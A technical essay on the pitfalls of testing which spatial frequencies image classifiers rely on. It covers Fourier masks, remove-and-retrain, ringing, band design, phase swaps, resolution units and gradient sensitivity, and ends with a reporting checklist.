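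Jo and Bengio's results for frequencies were similar. The mismatch accounted for about 16 of the 18 percentage points of accuracy that an ordinary network lost on low-pass CIFAR-10 images. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) later found a comparable drop in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, where a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 78.1% with the same mask radius of 11.

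*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes Hooker and colleagues' method, remove-and-retrain, as one of the more defensible tests of an explanation because it controls for this mismatch. However, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge, retraining produces a different network. The method therefore tests whether the information left in the data is enough for a network to learn the task. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024), for example, a network trained only on high-pass images identified which dataset an image came from with 79.2% accuracy. Fine detail therefore contains clues to an image's origin, but a network trained on complete images might not use them.

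An artificial dataset from Hooker and colleagues shows how far the two questions can diverge. Each example has 16 features,

$$\mathbf x=\frac{\mathbf a z}{10}+\mathbf d\eta+\frac{\boldsymbol\epsilon}{10},$$

and its label depends on whether z is positive. Only four entries of **a** differ from zero, so only four features contain information about the label. All 16 share the noise η. Hooker and colleagues removed the 12 uninformative features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, while with retraining it did not fall until they started to remove the informative features.

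They take this as evidence that the test without retraining goes wrong. But their least-squares model uses the uninformative features because subtracting them from the others cancels much of the shared noise, so deleting them harms it. After retraining, a new model can cancel the noise with the four informative features alone. The test without retraining is therefore right about the original model, and the test with retraining is right about the data. An image classifier might similarly use low frequencies that carry no information about the class to correct for the lighting.

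Retraining can also hide a frequency that the original network used. If two frequencies are interchangeable, a network retrained without one will learn to use the other. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) suggests the same explanation for a dataset in which removing important variables before retraining reduced accuracy only slightly. Hooker and colleagues recommend removing features in increasing amounts, since accuracy should fall sharply once the last substitute is gone.

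When each image has its own mask, a retrained network can also learn the label from the mask's shape. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes this form of label leakage for pixel masks. Using one mask for all images avoids it.

Another check is to keep the original network and fill the masked frequency band with the same band from another photograph, instead of setting it to zero. This makes the test images less strange, because they have a natural amount of contrast at every frequency. Luo and colleagues used this method to build training sets, and it would also work for testing a frozen network. But the borrowed band carries clues to the other photograph's class, so each image needs to be tested with bands from many photographs of different classes.

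### Ringing from sharp cut-offs

A mask that drops abruptly from 1 to 0 leaves ripples beside edges, an effect called ringing. Take a row of eight pixels with brightness 0, 0, 0, 0, 100, 100, 100, 100. If a mask keeps only frequencies up to 2 cycles, the row becomes approximately

25, −10, −10, 25, 75, 110, 110, 75.

The dark half now contains values below zero, and the bright half contains values above 100. Raising the cut-off in a longer row moves the ripples closer to the edge, but the largest one stays at about 9% of the step. A network that responds to thin lines could react to these ripples, just as it could react to the false edges that an optimised mask can introduce.

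Saving the filtered image in an ordinary image file clips its pixel values, so negative values become 0 and values above the maximum become the maximum. Clipping is non-linear, so it adds content at some of the frequencies that the mask removed.

Gaussian blur avoids ringing because it replaces each pixel with a positively weighted average of its neighbours, so the result can't be darker than the darkest pixel or brighter than the brightest one. But the boundary between bands is no longer sharp. In *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1 depends on a normalisation* (2026), the Gaussian filter for the band labelled 0–14 halves the amplitude at 7 cycles per image and passes about 6% of it at 14. Testing the same network with a sharp mask and a smooth one that both reach half strength at the same frequency would show whether ringing affects the result.

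The eight-pixel example also contains a less obvious edge. Its first pixel rises from 0 to 25 although its neighbour is dark, because the Fourier transform treats the row as repeating, which puts the last pixel next to the first. In a photograph with bright sky above dark ground, the top and bottom borders meet in the same way and add high frequencies that are not in the scene. In *Beyond Compression*, Kitessa and Zhao (2026) fade each image out towards its borders with a Hann window before measuring its spectrum. This works well for measurement but less well for masking, because the network would receive pictures with dark margins.

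### Bands of equal width and bands of equal power

Suppose an image's power is c/f² at every frequency. A thin ring of radius f and width df contains about 2πf df coefficients, so the power between f₁ and f₂ is

$$\int_{f_1}^{f_2}\frac{c}{f^2}\,2\pi f\,df=2\pi c\,\ln\frac{f_2}{f_1}.$$

Only the ratio of the two limits matters. The table shows two ways to divide the range from 1 to 112 cycles per image into four bands. This is the range of a 224-pixel photograph without the corners of its spectrum.

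| Band | Equal width | Share of power | Equal power (25% each) | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Innermost | 1–28 | 70.6% | 1–3.3 | about 30 |
| Second | 28–56 | 14.7% | 3.3–10.6 | about 320 |
| Third | 56–84 | 8.6% | 10.6–34.4 | about 3,400 |
| Outermost | 84–112 | 6.1% | 34.4–112 | about 36,000 |

If the bands have equal width, deleting the innermost removes more than 11 times as much power as deleting the outermost, so the innermost will probably look most important even if the network uses every unit of power equally. If the bands have equal power, the outermost has over a thousand times as many coefficients as the innermost, so a useful pattern could be in far more places. The outermost band may then look important as a whole although each of its frequencies matters little.

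Real photographs can also depart from the 1/f² law. *The Shape of Events* (2026) measured an exponent of 2.46 on ImageNet over intermediate frequencies. If that exponent held at all frequencies, the innermost of the four "equal-power" bands would contain about 47% of the power and the outermost about 9%. Researchers should therefore calculate band limits from the spectrum of their own test images, as Abello and colleagues did.

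Dividing each loss of accuracy by the power removed doesn't fully correct for these differences, because power also affects what a network learns in training. *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification* found that a dataset's spectral density mainly affects which frequencies networks learn first. A network may neglect a band because it had little power in the training images, even if the band contains useful information.

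### Where a pattern lies, and how its waves line up

A Fourier mask applies to the whole image at once. The signals 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 4, 0 have a bright sample in different places, but all four Fourier coefficients have amplitude 4 in both, so any mask removes the same power from each. If deleting a band makes a network fail on a picture of a zebra, the important pattern could be the animal's stripes or the grass behind it.

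With an outline of the object, one can filter only the object and then only the background, using a soft transition to avoid creating an edge at the join. The network's answers would show which part matters. Localised ripples, such as the shearlets used by Kolek and colleagues, give a finer map.

Deleting a wave removes both its amplitude and its phase, so failure doesn't reveal which one the network needed. One way to separate them is to combine the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another:

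$$x_{\text{mixed}}=\mathcal F^{-1}\bigl(|\mathcal Fx_1|\,e^{i\arg\mathcal Fx_2}\bigr).$$

Recombination joins the Fourier amplitudes of one input, x₁, with the phases of another, x₂. For example, giving 3, 1, 3, 1 the phases of 0, 4, 0, 0 produces 1, 3, 1, 3, which has the same stripes in new positions. *Amplitude-Phase Recombination* (2021) applies this method to the robustness of convolutional networks. If the network gives the mixed image the class of x₁, it relied more on amplitude, and if it gives the class of x₂, it relied more on phase. The second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because most photographs have similar amplitude spectra, so the swap may change the amplitudes very little.

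To test a single band, one can scramble its phases and keep its amplitudes. Shao and colleagues did the reverse in their training images, keeping the chosen band intact. If accuracy holds when the band is scrambled but falls when it is deleted, the network probably needs only the right amount of contrast in that band, as it might for a texture. If accuracy falls in both cases, the alignment of the waves may matter, but the scrambled waves may also be acting as noise.

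### Cut-offs at different resolutions

A wave with f cycles per image has f/N cycles per pixel in an image N pixels wide. The highest frequency the pixels can represent, the Nyquist frequency, is N/2 cycles per image, so the wave's frequency is 2f/N of that limit. A wave with 12 cycles per image repeats every 2.7 pixels in a 32-pixel image, where a kernel three pixels wide covers slightly more than one cycle. In a 224-pixel image, the wave repeats every 18.7 pixels, and the same kernel covers about a sixth of a cycle.

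Whether to keep cycles per image or cycles per pixel constant depends on the question. Enlarging a picture doesn't change the number of cycles per image, so this unit is suited to tracking the picture's content. Cycles per pixel are more relevant to a network's kernels. Cropping reduces the number of cycles per image, so a pattern with 20 cycles across the full picture has 10 in a crop half as wide.

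Neither unit makes different datasets comparable. Krishnamachari and colleagues applied low-pass masks to ordinary ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10 and on 25 ImageNet classes:

| Dataset | Cut-off, cycles per image | Share of Nyquist | Accuracy without mask | Accuracy with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 pixels | 5 | 31% | 94.9% | 18.6% |
| ImageNet classes, 224 pixels | 37 | 33% | 84.6% | 77.2% |
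| CIFAR-10, 32 pixels | 11 | 69% | 94.9% | 78.1% |
| ImageNet classes, 224 pixels | 20 | 18% | 84.6% | 54.2% |

With a cut-off at about a third of the Nyquist frequency, the CIFAR-10 network lost 76 points and the ImageNet network lost 7. The comparison reverses when the cut-off is measured in cycles per image. The ImageNet network lost 30 points at a cut-off of 20, while the CIFAR-10 network lost only 17 at a lower cut-off of 11.

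Enlarging an image adds pixels but no detail. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 224 pixels for one of its experiments. Apart from traces of the resizing, the enlarged images have almost no content above the original limit of 16 cycles per image along either axis. A high-pass mask at 50 cycles would leave them nearly empty, although 50 is less than half the new Nyquist frequency.

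Even when a cut-off is given in clear units, it can be uncertain what a mask did. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) defines its "high-pass" images as those that keep frequencies up to 0.2 of the Nyquist frequency and its "low-pass" images as those that keep frequencies above 0.8. The paper later treats low-pass filtering as removing high frequencies, so the two labels in the definition are probably swapped. An example of a filtered image would show whether they are.

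### Sensitivity from gradients

Krishnamachari and colleagues measure a network's use of frequencies without filtering the image. They compute the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixels, which shows how much the loss would change after a tiny change to each pixel, and then express g in terms of frequencies.

The derivation uses the unitary Fourier transform, which divides the forward sum by the square root of the number of pixels. With this scaling, the transform preserves inner products, so ⟨a, b⟩ = ⟨ℱa, ℱb⟩. Change the image's Fourier coefficients by a tiny amount δ. The pixels change by ℱ⁻¹δ, and to first order the loss changes by

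$$\langle g,\mathcal F^{-1}\delta\rangle=\langle\mathcal Fg,\mathcal F\mathcal F^{-1}\delta\rangle=\langle\mathcal Fg,\delta\rangle.$$

The gradient with respect to the coefficients is therefore ℱg, the Fourier transform of the pixel gradient g. For example, if the loss is x(0) − x(1) + x(2) − x(3), the pixel gradient is 1, −1, 1, −1, and its transform is nonzero only at frequency 2.

The network's Fourier sensitivity at distance k from the centre is the share of the gradient's power there:

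$$P_k=\frac{\sum_{r(u,v)=k}|\mathcal Fg(u,v)|^2}{\sum_{r(u,v)\ge1}|\mathcal Fg(u,v)|^2},$$

where r(u, v) is the distance rounded to a whole number. Krishnamachari and colleagues averaged these shares over 1,000 validation images. They also averaged the gradient over the three colour channels first, so equal and opposite sensitivities to red and green would cancel and disappear from the result.

Ordinary networks were most sensitive to high frequencies on CIFAR-10, middle frequencies on ImageNet and low frequencies on images of house numbers. Adversarially trained networks were most sensitive to low frequencies on all three. The spectra of adversarial perturbations closely matched these sensitivities, as expected, because projected gradient descent follows the same gradient.

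A gradient and a mask can give different results, as a made-up score shows. Let A, B and C be the strengths of three frequencies, and let the score be min(A, 1) + 0.1B + 5C.

| Frequency | Strength in the image | Derivative of the score | Fall in the score after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The gradient detects the network's sensitivity to C, which a deletion test misses because the image contains no C to delete. An attacker could change the score considerably by adding a little of C. The gradient also describes the network's behaviour on the original image, so it avoids the problem of unfamiliar inputs, and a single backward pass covers every frequency. But it misses A entirely, even though removing A does the most harm. A is well above the level at which its effect stops growing, so a tiny change to it makes no difference.

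The same disagreement may explain some of Krishnamachari and colleagues' results. They made networks sensitive mainly to low, middle or high frequencies by penalising the gradient's power outside the chosen range. On CIFAR-10 images low-pass filtered at 5 cycles, the high-frequency network was 25.1% accurate and the ordinary network 18.6%, although one would expect the high-frequency network to do worst. On the ImageNet classes, the adversarially trained network was sensitive mainly to low frequencies, but with a cut-off of 20 it was about as accurate as the ordinary one (54.3% against 54.2%).

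Gradients agreed better with noise tests, in which single waves caused the most errors at middle to high frequencies in the ordinary CIFAR-10 network and at low to middle frequencies in the house-number network. This makes sense because the gradient approximates the effect of very small amounts of noise. It is therefore a better guide to small perturbations than to the effect of removing a frequency band.

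### A reporting checklist

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* includes a reporting checklist for explanation methods in general. A report on a Fourier mask should give at least the following:

- **The mask.** Its formula, the image size in pixels, the cut-offs in cycles per image and as a share of the Nyquist frequency, and a sample filtered image.
- **The processing.** The order of resizing, cropping and masking, the treatment of the zero-frequency term, and any clipping or rescaling afterwards.
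- **The amount removed.** The share of coefficients and of power in each band, with the score for a control mask that removes equal power elsewhere.
- **Joint effects.** Retention and deletion scores for the same bands, and for combinations of bands where there are few enough to test.
- **Unfamiliarity.** Scores with the missing band set to zero and with it filled from other photographs. Scores after retraining belong in a separate column, as evidence about the data.
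- **Ringing.** Scores for a sharp and a smooth version of the mask.
- **The claim.** Whether it concerns amplitude, phase or location, and which test separates them. A claim about what causes robustness also needs an experiment that changes the network's use of frequencies, since a correlation across networks isn't enough.
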